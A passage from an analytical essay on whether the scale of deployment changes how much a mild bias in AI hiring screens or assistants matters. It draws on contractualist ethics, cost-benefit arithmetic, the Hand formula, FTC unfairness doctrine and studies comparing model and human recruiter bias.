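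Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a choice by prior risk, meaning the risk each person faces before the outcome is known. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Judged by resulting losses, the first vaccine is better, because about a thousand children would die with the second, and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Judged by prior risk, the second is better. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine gives each child an expected value of 9.99, compared with 8 for the first. Someone who cared only about one child would choose the second vaccine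 for her, and Frick argues the same reasoning holds for each of the million.

Judging by resulting losses also makes it hard to justify driving and flying, because they will kill somebody if enough people do them, and the victim's complaint is stronger than that of anyone who has to stay at home. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles are really forms of aggregation, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to everyday risks. Scanlon once judged by resulting losses but later changed his position, crediting Frick. John (2014) finds in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that judging by prior risk fits common intuitions in many cases where saving the greater number conflicts with saving those most at risk, though possibly not in all.

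Rüger objects to judging by prior risk with a story about twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes. A villain will shoot either at the one weak box, which would kill the person inside, or at the twenty-five strong ones, which would permanently disfigure the people inside and leave them at 9.5 on the scale from 0 to 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, people who refuse to add will spare her. If the boxes are opaque, every hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Judging by prior risk, one should then let him kill whoever is in the weak box, and Rüger cannot see why hiding the hostages should matter. Each hostage's expected value averages the outcomes across all twenty-six boxes, so the method lets twenty-five smaller injuries outweigh a death, just as adding them up could. *Contractualism and Compensation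 for Risk Impositions* argues that judging by prior risk also cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation.

Judging the screening model by prior risk supports the per-interaction standard. The strongest complaint anyone in group B can make is that their chance was half a point lower. If that complaint is too weak to make the lean unacceptable in a small office, it is too weak at any volume.

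Judging by the losses that result need not lead to that standard, because the chance that at least one person loses an interview rises with the number of applicants. That chance is about 5% with ten applicants from group B, 39% with a hundred, and over 99% with a thousand. Someone who looks only at the single worst loss would therefore care about volume up to roughly a thousand applicants and hardly at all beyond that, while someone who also adds up the losses would care about it all the way to 25,000.

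Steuwer thinks the size of the complaint depends on whether the victim's fate is already settled. In a case he takes from Michael Otsuka, a government can release a hazard where one known man will lose his leg, or as a cloud of dust over 40 million Californians. The dust will kill exactly one of them, a woman whose genes make it fatal to her. She is certain to die, so she has the full complaint, even though nobody knows who she is and each Californian appears to face a risk of only one in 40 million. If a random process picked the victim instead, Steuwer would discount the complaint.

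A screening model that always gives the same result for the same résumé is like the dust. Once the applications are in, its bias is certain to push particular people below the cut-off, and by Steuwer's reasoning each of them can complain of losing an interview. If the software chose randomly among borderline candidates, they could complain only of a lower chance of getting one. An employer could therefore weaken every complaint by adding a lottery, even though just as many interviews would be lost. It seems strange that this would make a biased system more acceptable.

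### Lost interviews and a slight slant

Suppose one engineer would lose her job if the screening model were corrected. The table shows how much weight the applicants' side gets under each view, for two descriptions of the same lean. The last column instead covers the slight slant that 100 million readers never act on.

| View | 5 million people with a half-point lower chance | 25,000 people who lose an interview | 100 million slightly slanted readers |
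|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 25,000 expected lost interviews | 25,000 lost interviews | The sum of 100 million tiny harms |
| One person at a time | One half-point lower chance | One lost interview | One tiny harm |
| Middle view | Probably nothing | 25,000 lost interviews | Nothing |

Under full aggregation, the lean has the same weight whether it is described as 5 million slightly lower chances of an interview or as 25,000 lost interviews, and that weight grows with volume. If we compare only one person's loss with another's, volume adds nothing once somebody is sure to be affected. On the middle view, the description matters. A half-point lower chance of an interview is probably too small to set against the loss of a job, even when 5 million people face it. But someone could reasonably protect her own interview before a stranger's job, so lost interviews count, and 25,000 of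 them can outweigh the engineer's loss.

The views disagree less if the losses are more serious. If only two of the 25,000 interviews would have led to jobs, two people lose as much as the engineer would. Scanlon's tie-breaker then favours correcting the model, even for someone who refuses to add up losses across people, provided she judges by the losses that result. Taurek would still allow either choice.

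If the number of interviews is fixed, however, we cannot explain what is wrong with the lean by counting losses. Correcting it moves 12,500 interviews from group A to group B, so there are as many losers as winners, and each person's chance rises or falls by the same quarter of a percentage point. The objection has to be that the lean treats group B unfairly, and Zhang points out that people can complain of unfair or demeaning treatment as well as of being worse off. A complaint about unfair treatment does not obviously become stronger when the model treats more people that way.

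The views differ most over a slant that stays trivial for every reader, but the middle view excludes trivial harms only when someone on the other side has something serious at stake. If correcting the slant costs a thousand shareholders a few dollars each, nobody has much at stake, so the small losses on both sides count and the number of readers matters again. Few corrections would put anyone out of work, so in practice the middle view may often lead to the same conclusion as full aggregation.

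*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* argues that harms to different people never add up. One of its cases against the middle view is an astronomically large audience that waits a few extra minutes for a show because the stage manager was chatting and forgot to call the conductor. Nothing serious justified the delay, so the middle view gives no reason to exclude the small harms, and their sum should be a moral catastrophe. Yet the delay hardly seems to matter. The paper suggests that moral importance may be like sprinting ability, which people have to different degrees but which can't be added up across a group of runners.

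Defenders of the middle view could answer that it is a rule for choosing between competing claims and doesn't have to settle how bad a delay is in itself. The stage manager's choice was easy because he could have spared everyone the wait without giving anything up. If a developer could remove a harmful slant with no downside, it should do so on any of these views, whether the assistant has one reader or 100 million.

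The views differ when removing the slant costs money. A $1 million correction costs one cent per reader if there are 100 million readers, or $1 per reader if there are a million. On full aggregation, and on the middle view if nobody bears a serious burden, one should ask whether avoiding the slant is worth that much per reader, and the answer can change as the readership grows. Someone who refuses to add harms across people would compare one reader's slightly lowered opinion of a tax policy with what one shareholder would pay, so the number of readers would not affect the result.

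## Whether benefits that grow with volume cancel the harm

A developer can accept that small harms to different people add up and still deny that volume matters, because benefits add up too. If each decision brings an average benefit b and an average harm h, measured in the same units, then N decisions bring a total of

N(b − h)

This total has the same sign for any N, so a model whose benefits exceed its harms over ten decisions will also do more good than harm over 10 billion. If its harms exceed its benefits, the developer shouldn't deploy it at any volume.

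Suppose the screening model saves employers $3 in reading time per application, and losing an interview costs an applicant the equivalent of $200. The half-point lean against group B loses one interview for every 400 applications across both groups, so h is $0.50 and the net benefit is $2.50 per application. That comes to $25,000 for 10,000 applications and $25 million for 10 million. The release tolerance is 3 percentage points at either volume, because h reaches $3 at that gap. Anyone who withdrew the model because it had reached 10 million applications would give up $30 million in savings to prevent $5 million in harm. Drug regulators face similar arithmetic, since doubling the number of patients usually doubles both the number a medicine helps and the number it injures.

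Higher volume can even raise the release tolerance. If the model costs $2 million to develop and handles 1 million applications, each application's share of the cost is $2. That leaves $1 of benefit per application to set against the harm, which allows a gap of only 1 percentage point. With 10 million applications, the share falls to $0.20 and the tolerable gap rises to 2.8 points. On this reasoning, a popular product may have a larger gap than an unpopular one and still be worth releasing.

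### Repairing the model once or paying for every decision

The argument so far compares using the model with not using it, but a developer can often correct the lean and keep the model. As before, a one-off repair that costs C is worth making when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. If it removes harm d from each decision, that means

d > C/N

The benefit b is the same with or without the repair, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The repair tolerance, measured as dollars of harm per decision, therefore shrinks with volume however useful the model is. In the running example, a $1 million repair that removed the whole lean would prevent $0.50 of harm per application, so it would pay for itself after 2 million applications. An employer with 1 million applications could reasonably use the model as it is. A vendor with 10 million could also reasonably release it, but could not justify leaving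 it uncorrected.

In this formula, N counts only the decisions the model has not yet made, because a repair cannot undo earlier rejections. A developer about to replace a model therefore has less reason to fix it than one who expects to keep it for years, unless the replacement would inherit the tendency.

An employer could instead pay a second reader to check borderline applications, at an average cost of c per application. N then cancels, and the check is worth its cost whenever d is larger than c. The table compares a $1 million retraining with a second reader who costs $0.40 per application, assuming either would remove the whole lean.

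| Decisions still to come | Harm per decision that justifies retraining | Harm per decision that justifies a second reader | Repair tolerance with both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 1 million | $1 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 10 million | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| 1 billion | $0.001 | $0.40 | $0.001 |

If retraining were the only repair, a small employer could justify tolerating almost $10 of harm per decision. The option of using a second reader lowers this repair tolerance to $0.40. It stays there up to 2.5 million decisions, where retraining becomes the cheaper option, and falls as volume grows further.

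In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, the law professors McKenna and Hartzog (2026) describe a similar switch in copyright enforcement. Online platforms can receive so many complaints about infringing uploads that handling each one individually becomes very expensive, which gives them a strong incentive to build automated systems such as YouTube's Content ID. The platform pays a fixed cost for the software, which handles complaints more efficiently but harms users each time it mistakenly blocks a legitimate upload.

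The cost of delay also grows with volume. Suppose the screening model would handle 10 million applications a year and the repair takes a month. If the vendor holds the model back until it is fixed, employers lose about $2.5 million in savings, and group B avoids about $417,000 in harm. By this reckoning, the vendor should release the model immediately and repair it while people use it.

That conclusion assumes that the repair will cost no more later. McKenna and Hartzog argue that a technology becomes harder to restrict as people come to rely on it. Their example is facial recognition, which is becoming part of phones, airline check-ins and doorbells while regulators wait for proof of specific harm to individuals. If C grows in proportion to N, the repair tolerance no longer shrinks with volume, and a developer gains nothing by waiting for the product to grow. A lean in a screening model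 is probably easier to remove than a network of cameras, but employers may have chosen their cut-offs to suit the old scores, and each would have to choose a new one.

### When benefits shrink or harms grow

Volume cancels out of the release decision only if the benefit and harm per application stay the same at every volume. The benefit may fall as volume grows, because the first employers to buy a screening model are probably those with thousands of applicants for each job, and later buyers with a dozen applicants save less. Harm per application can also rise, for instance when so many employers use the same model that it rejects the same people everywhere.

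Suppose that, for either reason, the average net benefit starts at $2.50 per application and falls by 10 cents with each additional million applications.

| Applications | Total if the net benefit is constant | Total if the net benefit falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $2.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 10 million | $25 million | $15 million |
| 20 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| 30 million | $75 million | −$15 million |

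In the last column, the total peaks at about $15.6 million when the model has screened 12.5 million applications. Each application after that does more harm than good, although the total stays positive until 25 million. A reviewer who checked only whether total benefits exceeded total harms would approve the model at 20 million applications, even though the total would be higher at 10 million.

Harm and benefit can also shrink together. People who use an assistant more may bring it less important questions, so they gain less from a good answer and lose less from a flattering one. Anyone who claims that volume changes the verdict therefore has to show that the ratio of b to h changes.

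Ohm (2018), in *Regulating at Scale*, argues that harm often grows faster than a company does. He criticises laws that treat a company twice as large as only twice as harmful, such as those that assess $10,000 for each victim of wiretapping. In a passage that McKenna and Hartzog quote, he says a platform with a billion users is more than a hundred times as powerful and potentially harmful as one with 10 million. One of his reasons is that we might feel more compelled to prevent a small harm to a million out of a billion users than the same harm to ten out of 10,000. That is a good objection to judging harm by its rate, which is 0.1% in both cases. But it doesn't show that harm grows faster than the company, because harm that grew only in proportion to users would already be 100,000 times as great in the first case. His more relevant reasons are that online platforms can expand into new countries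 without attending to local regulators, and that size brings power, particularly in AI.

### More of the same harm or a new kind of harm

McKenna and Hartzog think correcting the arithmetic is not enough. They distinguish cases where "scale is more" from cases where "scale is different". In the first, an activity has the same types of effects at every volume, and those effects grow with volume, whether or not in proportion. In the second, new types of effects appear beyond some volume.

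Wider use of facial recognition can cause two kinds of harm. If the software misidentifies people with dark skin more often than others, wider use means more wrongful arrests and more people turned away from concerts. If cameras everywhere run the software, people also can no longer go out in public without being recognised. That loss is different in kind from wrongful arrests, and even a perfectly accurate system would cause it.

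A law that applies only above some volume doesn't prove that scale is different in their sense. When a one-off repair becomes worth its cost at 2 million applications, the right decision changes but the harm is still lost interviews. McKenna and Hartzog would call that "more". Their hiring example of "different" is Creel and Hellman's, in which a widely shared algorithm shuts people out of whole careers. The developer then needs an extra term in the total:

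N(b − h) − X

where X is the new harm, which is zero at low volume. Because X doesn't simply grow in proportion to N, the total can turn negative even if b is larger than h. A trial at one small employer would reveal nothing about X.

The distinction is not always clear. McKenna and Hartzog apply it to dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate people, such as extra steps in cancelling an account. Each one is a minor annoyance, but together they may make it hard to concentrate and leave people distrustful of anything online. One could equally describe this as many small annoyances passing a threshold, and McKenna and Hartzog concede something similar about the many privacy choices websites offer. Which description we use matters less than whether a measurement at low volume would have predicted the effect.

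New effects can also be beneficial. A social network becomes more valuable to each member as others join, so b rises with N, and the release tolerance rises with it. Widespread use can also remove a harm. Electric cars endangered pedestrians who listened for engines, so regulators required artificial engine noise. If every car were electric, people would probably stop relying on the sound. McKenna and Hartzog accept that attention to scale sometimes supports less regulation. They still recommend that lawmakers lean towards precaution and review their rules periodically, because the effects of scale may become clear only after they occur.

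### Gains for employers and losses for applicants

The total N(b − h) also doesn't show who gains and who loses. At 10 million applications, employers save $30 million and group B loses $5 million. At 100 million, both figures are ten times as large, and the employers' savings still come at group B's expense.

The employers could compensate group B and still be $25 million ahead. Because nobody can identify the 25,000 people who lost an interview, the employers would have to pay $1 to each of the 5 million applicants from group B, which is exactly the average loss from their half-point lower chance. Someone who judges by prior risk could accept that as full compensation, but someone who judges by the resulting losses would object that 25,000 people each lost $200 and received $1. If the employers don't pay, the fact that they could helps neither the 5 million who faced the lower chance nor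 the 25,000 who lost an interview.

This is a strong objection to the claim that benefits cancel harm, but it doesn't make volume relevant, because the same objection applies in an office with 200 applicants. Flattery is a little different because the same users receive both the help and the flattery. Each of them might accept the combination in advance, although a few will end up much worse off.

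The separation between winners and losers has a larger effect on repairs, because the employer pays for the correction and the applicants receive the benefit. An employer that counts only its own money would spend C and gain nothing, so it will leave the lean in place at any volume. Liability can change that by making the employer pay for harm to others.

### The Hand formula

American courts have a well-known formula for deciding when someone should have taken a precaution. It comes from a dispute about the *Anna C*, a barge that broke loose from a New York pier in January 1944, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The owner's attendant had left the barge 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he could have called nearby tugs to pump out the water.

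In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions, so that "liability depends upon whether B is less than L multiplied by P". He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours and therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

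In the terms of the screening example, P is p, L is s, and B is the cost of a repair. Hand compared one precaution with the harm it would have prevented. He did not weigh the benefits of shipping flour by barge against the damage from barges that break loose, just as b drops out of the repair decision. The usefulness of an activity therefore does not generally excuse its operator for omitting a worthwhile precaution.

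The formula has no term for N, and whether N matters depends on the precaution. Suppose the expected damage is $10 per barge per day and an attendant costs $8. The owner should employ one for each barge, whether the fleet has one barge or a hundred. Now suppose a $50,000 design for stronger moorings would protect the whole fleet for a year of 300 working days, with negligible further cost. It would prevent $3,000 of damage for one barge and $300,000 for a hundred, so doing without it would be reasonable for the owner of the single barge but not for the owner of the fleet. More generally, McKenna and Hartzog point out that the legal conclusion depends on how fast the burden and the expected harm each rise with the amount of activity.

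Applying the formula to a mild tendency would be difficult in practice. Only about one in a hundred of group B's rejections is due to the lean, so no rejected applicant could show that the lean probably caused her rejection. If applicants had to prove this in separate lawsuits, all 25,000 justified claims would fail. A class action, in which many people sue together, can address the total harm. McKenna and Hartzog note that class actions combine the harms of the class members but do nothing for outsiders whom the activity also affects.

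A company can also escape liability for a kind of harm partly because that harm would reach so many people. Under the economic loss doctrine, American courts refuse compensation for financial losses that don't follow from injury to a person or damage to property. McKenna and Hartzog say the usual justification is that the amount of liability would otherwise become unmanageable.

### The FTC's test for unfair practices

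The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair business practices without waiting for a victim to sue. According to an FTC speech, the agency alarmed Congress in the 1970s by misusing this power to legislate against whatever it saw as violations of public policy. The FTC (1980) then adopted a narrower test in a policy statement sent to two senators. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote essentially the same test into law in 1994, and the statute bars the FTC from using public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair (U.S. Code, 2018).

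The 1980 statement excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms". But under a footnote, an injury may be substantial "if it does a small harm to a large number of people". So for this part of the test, a harm too small to concern the agency can become substantial as volume grows. The footnote doesn't specify how many people must be harmed, and the statute doesn't define "substantial".

The FTC said it would find a practice unfair only if it was "injurious in its net effects". If benefits and harms both grow in proportion to volume, the net effect has the same sign at every volume. A small harm to a billion people could therefore count as substantial and still be lawful because a slightly larger benefit reached the same people. The agency also said it would consider the burdens a remedy would impose, including burdens on society such as extra paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. If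 those burdens are fixed, volume matters again, as it does with a one-off repair.

The size of the benefits then depends on how the practice is defined. They are large if the practice is offering a helpful but slightly flattering chatbot, but if it is leaving the flattery uncorrected, they include only the money saved and the usefulness kept by not fixing it. The FTC's example supports the narrower definition. A seller who omits complex technical data may make it harder for buyers to choose but may also be able to charge less, and the agency would weigh those effects of the omission, not the value of the whole product.

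The test suits some mild tendencies better than others. A chatbot user who loses money on a bad plan has suffered an injury the agency normally counts, and she can't easily avoid flattery she can't detect. A reader whose opinion of a tax policy falls slightly has a weaker case, because under the statement, emotional and other subjective harms will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. For the screening model, it is unclear whether job applicants are consumers, since the employer buys the software.

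A repair can create its own legal risks. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement, under its separate power over deception, about AI developers who deliberately steer answers towards goals other than accuracy. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) explains that, in the agency's view, even steering intended to comply with a state discrimination law could deceive users if the developer doesn't disclose it properly. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) notes that the proposal is not binding and that errors due to technological limitations would not by themselves be a violation.

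In the running example, an accidental lean is not legally safer than a deliberate correction, because the two groups are equally qualified and removing the lean makes the model more accurate. The risk is greater for a developer who equalises pass rates between groups whose qualifications differ, or who makes an assistant avoid controversial topics. According to National Law Review, a single notice that later disappears into the fine print would probably not be enough, and the more a design departs from what users expect, the more persistent and prominent the disclosure would have to be. A repeated warning takes some of the user's attention each time and perhaps reduces their trust. That burden would not shrink per answer as volume grew, whereas the engineering cost of the repair would.

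## Comparing the model with the people it replaces

The figure of 25,000 lost interviews comes from comparing the screening model with a hypothetical one that treats both groups alike. Employers may not have that option. Without the model, most would pay recruiters to read the applications, and recruiters have biases too. If group B would lose more interviews to the recruiters' bias than to the model's, it is better off with the model.

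Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, defend this comparison. Critics who find bias in an algorithm often want people to take the decision back, as happened at the University of Texas after complaints about software that scored applicants to its computer science department. That can increase bias if the people are more biased than the algorithm. Bambauer and Zarsky write that studies comparing algorithms directly with people tend to find less bias in the algorithms. But they don't presume that an algorithm is ethical, and they consider needless bias a proper target for regulation.

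The human baseline is the error or bias of the people who would otherwise make the decisions. If it is p_h and the model's gap is p_m, replacing people with the model changes the expected harm by

N × (p_m − p_h) × s

The sign doesn't depend on N. If people would otherwise have made all the decisions, the release tolerance is p_h at any volume. Like the model's other benefits, an advantage over recruiters matters only in deciding whether to release the model, and is no reason to skip a worthwhile repair.

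### Bias among large American employers

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They chose up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications to most jobs. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one, and the researchers assigned the other details at random. Within 30 days, employers tried to contact 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black applicants, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

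Most companies had a mild bias and a few had a very large one. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. If every company received the same number of applications, the gap was about 5 percentage points in the worst fifth and about 1.3 in the rest. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

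The experiment measured what companies did, including through any software they already used, so the 2.1 points don't reflect human decisions alone. Kline and colleagues found little variation between the outside firms that run companies' hiring websites, and think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies.

### Which person, if any

Comparing a model with the average company can mislead, because the companies that buy it may not be average. A model with a gap of 1.6 points would beat the average of 2.1 but do worse than the better four-fifths of companies, whose gap is 1.3 points. Black applicants would lose more interviews than before if only those companies bought it, and far fewer if only the worst fifth did.

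The best available person is a stricter baseline. Kline and colleagues found much smaller gaps at companies with centralised recruiting, so some employers might be able to reduce their bias without buying a model. A company that could get its gap close to zero that way has little reason to accept a model's gap of half a point. But there are only so many careful recruiters, so the comparison becomes less realistic as the number of applications grows.

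The alternative to a person working alone is often a person working with a model. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested one such arrangement with a recruitment firm by randomly assigning 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). In all three groups, human recruiters decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardised test.

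Applicants with an AI interviewer were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse. Since starts and retention rose by almost the same proportion, the people hired after AI interviews seem to have stayed about as often as other hires. The abstract of Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version adds that the hired workers' productivity did not fall. It also describes the AI interviews as more consistent across applicants, and associates this consistency with gathering more information relevant to hiring.

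The model's consistency helped in this experiment, because random differences between interviewers had been obscuring what applicants could do. In arguments about scale, consistency usually counts against a model, because a consistent lean affects everyone. But the experiment doesn't show that a model can replace recruiters as judges, and its main results concern hiring, not gaps between groups. The evidence on discrimination comes from a survey of participants. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination half as often as those interviewed by a person. Such reports could fall without any change in who gets the job, particularly if people are slower to suspect a machine.

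A more accurate tool can even increase discrimination when a biased person uses it. *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) shows this with a theoretical model of lending. Suppose a loan officer refuses white applicants whose predicted risk is above 50 on a scale of 100, and minority applicants above 40. One applicant from each group has a true risk of 45. If predictions are typically off by 10 points, the officer refuses the minority applicant 69% of the time and the white applicant 31% of the time. If new software cuts the typical error to 2 points, the figures become 99% and 1%. The software treats both applicants alike, but because it is more accurate, it less often underestimates the minority applicant's risk by enough to meet the officer's stricter cutoff.

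For applicants whose true risk is 30, the same improvement closes the gap, because the officer now correctly approves nearly everyone. The overall effect depends on how many people are near the cut-off. Khan also assumes that officers don't adjust their bias in the short run. So if discrimination rises after an employer adopts a model, the cause may be the people who use it, in which case retraining the model would not help.

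People can also absorb a model's bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. They resisted only when the bias was extreme. A human reviewer may therefore offer the least protection against a mild tendency. The mirroring can help or harm, depending on the reviewer's own bias. Recruiters with a two-point gap would improve by copying a model with a half-point gap, while recruiters with no gap would get worse.

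Finally, the model may not be replacing a human decision at all. Suppose an employer scores all its staff every week for signs that they are about to resign, only because software has made this cheap. Nobody did the scoring before, so the human baseline is zero and all the harm from any tendency in the model's scores is new.

### Language models reading résumés

In an experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues, summarised in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), five models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black men 0.3 points less than white men with the same qualifications, white women 0.2 points more and Black women 0.4 points more. If employers accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with white men, Black men's chances of passing would be 1.4 percentage points lower,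 white women's 1.4 points higher and Black women's 1.7 points higher. All five models favoured women, and most scored Black men below white men.

The researchers estimate that such a gap could affect about 150,000 Black men, 190,000 Black women and 820,000 white women in the United States, even if employers used the tools only for entry-level jobs. Those totals measure the model against equal treatment and don't subtract the discrimination that the same people would have faced from human recruiters.

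Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, modelled their test on the experiment by Kline and colleagues to make that comparison easier. They gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name, and asked for a one-word decision on whether to arrange a phone screen. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, approved candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Gao and colleagues consider this larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. However, it is almost identical to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report.

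Of the thirteen newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although two of those results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap between Black and white names. Most of the newer models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, found a similar pattern in 29 models judging candidates for 177 occupations. The table compares their estimates for post-trained models with results from earlier experiments on human employers. Each figure shows how much more or less often candidates in a group received positive responses than otherwise identical candidates outside it.

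| Candidates | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |
| Female | 4% more | 13% more |

By these figures, disabled candidates would do better with the models than with people, though still worse than equally qualified rivals. Men would do worse than before. Total bias can therefore fall while bias rises against people who previously faced little, and an improved average is a weak answer to their complaint. Gao and colleagues likewise regard a tendency to favour Black candidates as a failure of equal treatment, regardless of how human employers behave.

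### Why the gaps are hard to compare

The human baseline varies. Wang and colleagues' figure for race is a deficit of 32%, while the contact rates that Kline and colleagues found amount to a deficit of about 8%. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may discriminate less than others. A model that passed 15% fewer Black candidates would look better than the first baseline and worse than the second.

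Percentage points can also mislead when pass rates differ. A 2.1-point gap removes about 8% of a group's interviews if a quarter of applicants would otherwise pass, but about 4% if half would.

Two tests of the same model can also disagree. In the experiment by An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo put Black men 1.4 points behind white men and Black women 0.3 points ahead of white women. Averaged over the sexes, the racial gap is roughly half a point, about a quarter of the gap that Gao and colleagues found. One test applied a cut-off to scores and the other asked for a yes or no. Averaging can also hide a penalty, so some newer models could still mark down Black men even though newer models were found not to favour white names overall.

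The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tests of six models, assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates and coded exclusionary wording lowered those of non-White candidates by a large amount. Gao and colleagues showed their models only the firm, job title, location and date of each advertisement, so their test could not have detected either effect.

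Kline and colleagues signalled race through names, while Wang and colleagues stated it outright. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models to avoid open bias but leaves hidden bias intact, such as bias against people who write in a Black American dialect. If so, a model could favour candidates described as Black and still penalise real applicants whose race shows only in their writing. The safest comparison would give a company's recruiters and its model the same applications and job advertisements, and apply the company's cut-off to both.

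### A lower rate and a larger total

Suppose recruiters screen 1 million applications from group B with a gap of 2.1 percentage points, so that 21,000 people lose an interview. A model with a gap of half a point replaces the recruiters. Because it is cheap, employers use it to screen 5 million applications from group B, and 25,000 people lose an interview. The total has risen by 4,000 even though the rate has fallen by about three-quarters.

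For the first million applications, the model is better because it reduces lost interviews from 21,000 to 5,000. The other 4 million applications result in 20,000 lost interviews, and whether those are an added harm depends on what would have happened to these applications without the model.

| The other 4 million applications without the model | Interviews lost to bias without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
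| Recruiters screen them with a 2.1-point gap | 105,000 | 25,000 |
| Employers choose by lottery | 21,000 | 25,000 |
| Nobody reads them and everyone is rejected | 21,000 | 25,000 |

In the first case, group B loses 80,000 fewer interviews with the model, and the apparent increase comes from comparing 5 million applications with 1 million. In the second, group B loses 4,000 more interviews with the model, provided the lottery would have passed as many people. The model breaks even if whatever the employers would have done instead had a gap of 0.1 points in the other 4 million cases, and it reduces the total loss if that gap would have been larger.

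The third row has the same numbers as the second, but group B's position is very different. If the model passes 49.5% of the 4 million, group B gains 1.98 million interviews that nobody would have offered otherwise. Its members can fairly complain that they get 20,000 fewer than they would at group A's pass rate, but they would get far fewer if the model were withdrawn. If employers had a fixed number of interviews to give, however, the new interviews would be taken from other applicants, and most of the apparent gain would disappear.

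Volume therefore matters to the release decision when the model makes decisions that people would not have made at all. A vendor that claims credit for replacing biased recruiters should be able to show how many of its model's decisions replaced a recruiter's, because the 2.1 points are irrelevant to the rest.

### Asking for more than human performance

A model shared by employers can reject the same person everywhere, which is one reason to demand more of it than of a recruiter. Fortune (2026) reports a simulation with one vendor's hiring models in which an applicant needed at least 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. A model with a lower average gap than recruiters could therefore still leave more people rejected everywhere.

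A model may also be harder to hold accountable than the people it replaces. Wang and colleagues point out that human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of employers, so regulators can in principle deal with it firm by firm, whereas the pattern they found appeared in models from every vendor tested. An applicant can also ask a recruiter for reasons, though Bambauer and Zarsky reply that these may not be the true ones, and that "the brain is a 'black box' too".

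Marin-Llobet and colleagues add that models amplify human bias, and that biased decisions later return as training data and make the next model worse. If this is right, a model that is no more biased than people today may be more biased than they are in five years. Their commentary covers many kinds of bias, and one of its three authors discloses owning equity in a company that works on debiasing models. Gao and colleagues provide evidence against a steady worsening of racial bias in résumé screening. They found that OpenAI's models went from favouring white names to slightly favouring Black names, and then to no significant gap.

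Part of the case for accepting parity is that a model is much easier to test than the people it replaces. Kline and colleagues needed more than 83,000 applications and over a year to study 108 companies, and could confidently identify 23 that discriminated against Black applicants. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through each of fourteen models and did not have to wait for callbacks. A vendor can also correct a model once for all its customers, while retraining thousands of recruiters is slow and may not work. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' interview assessments that were absent from the AI's. But ease of testing justifies leniency only if somebody runs the tests and acts on the results.

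Delay can also harm the group that a stricter standard is meant to protect. Suppose a vendor could spend a year reducing the model's gap from 0.5 to 0.1 points, and recruiters with a 2.1-point gap would screen 1 million applications from group B in the meantime. Group B would get 16,000 fewer interviews that year than if the original model had been deployed immediately. The better model would then give group B 4,000 more interviews a year than the original, so making up the loss would take four years.

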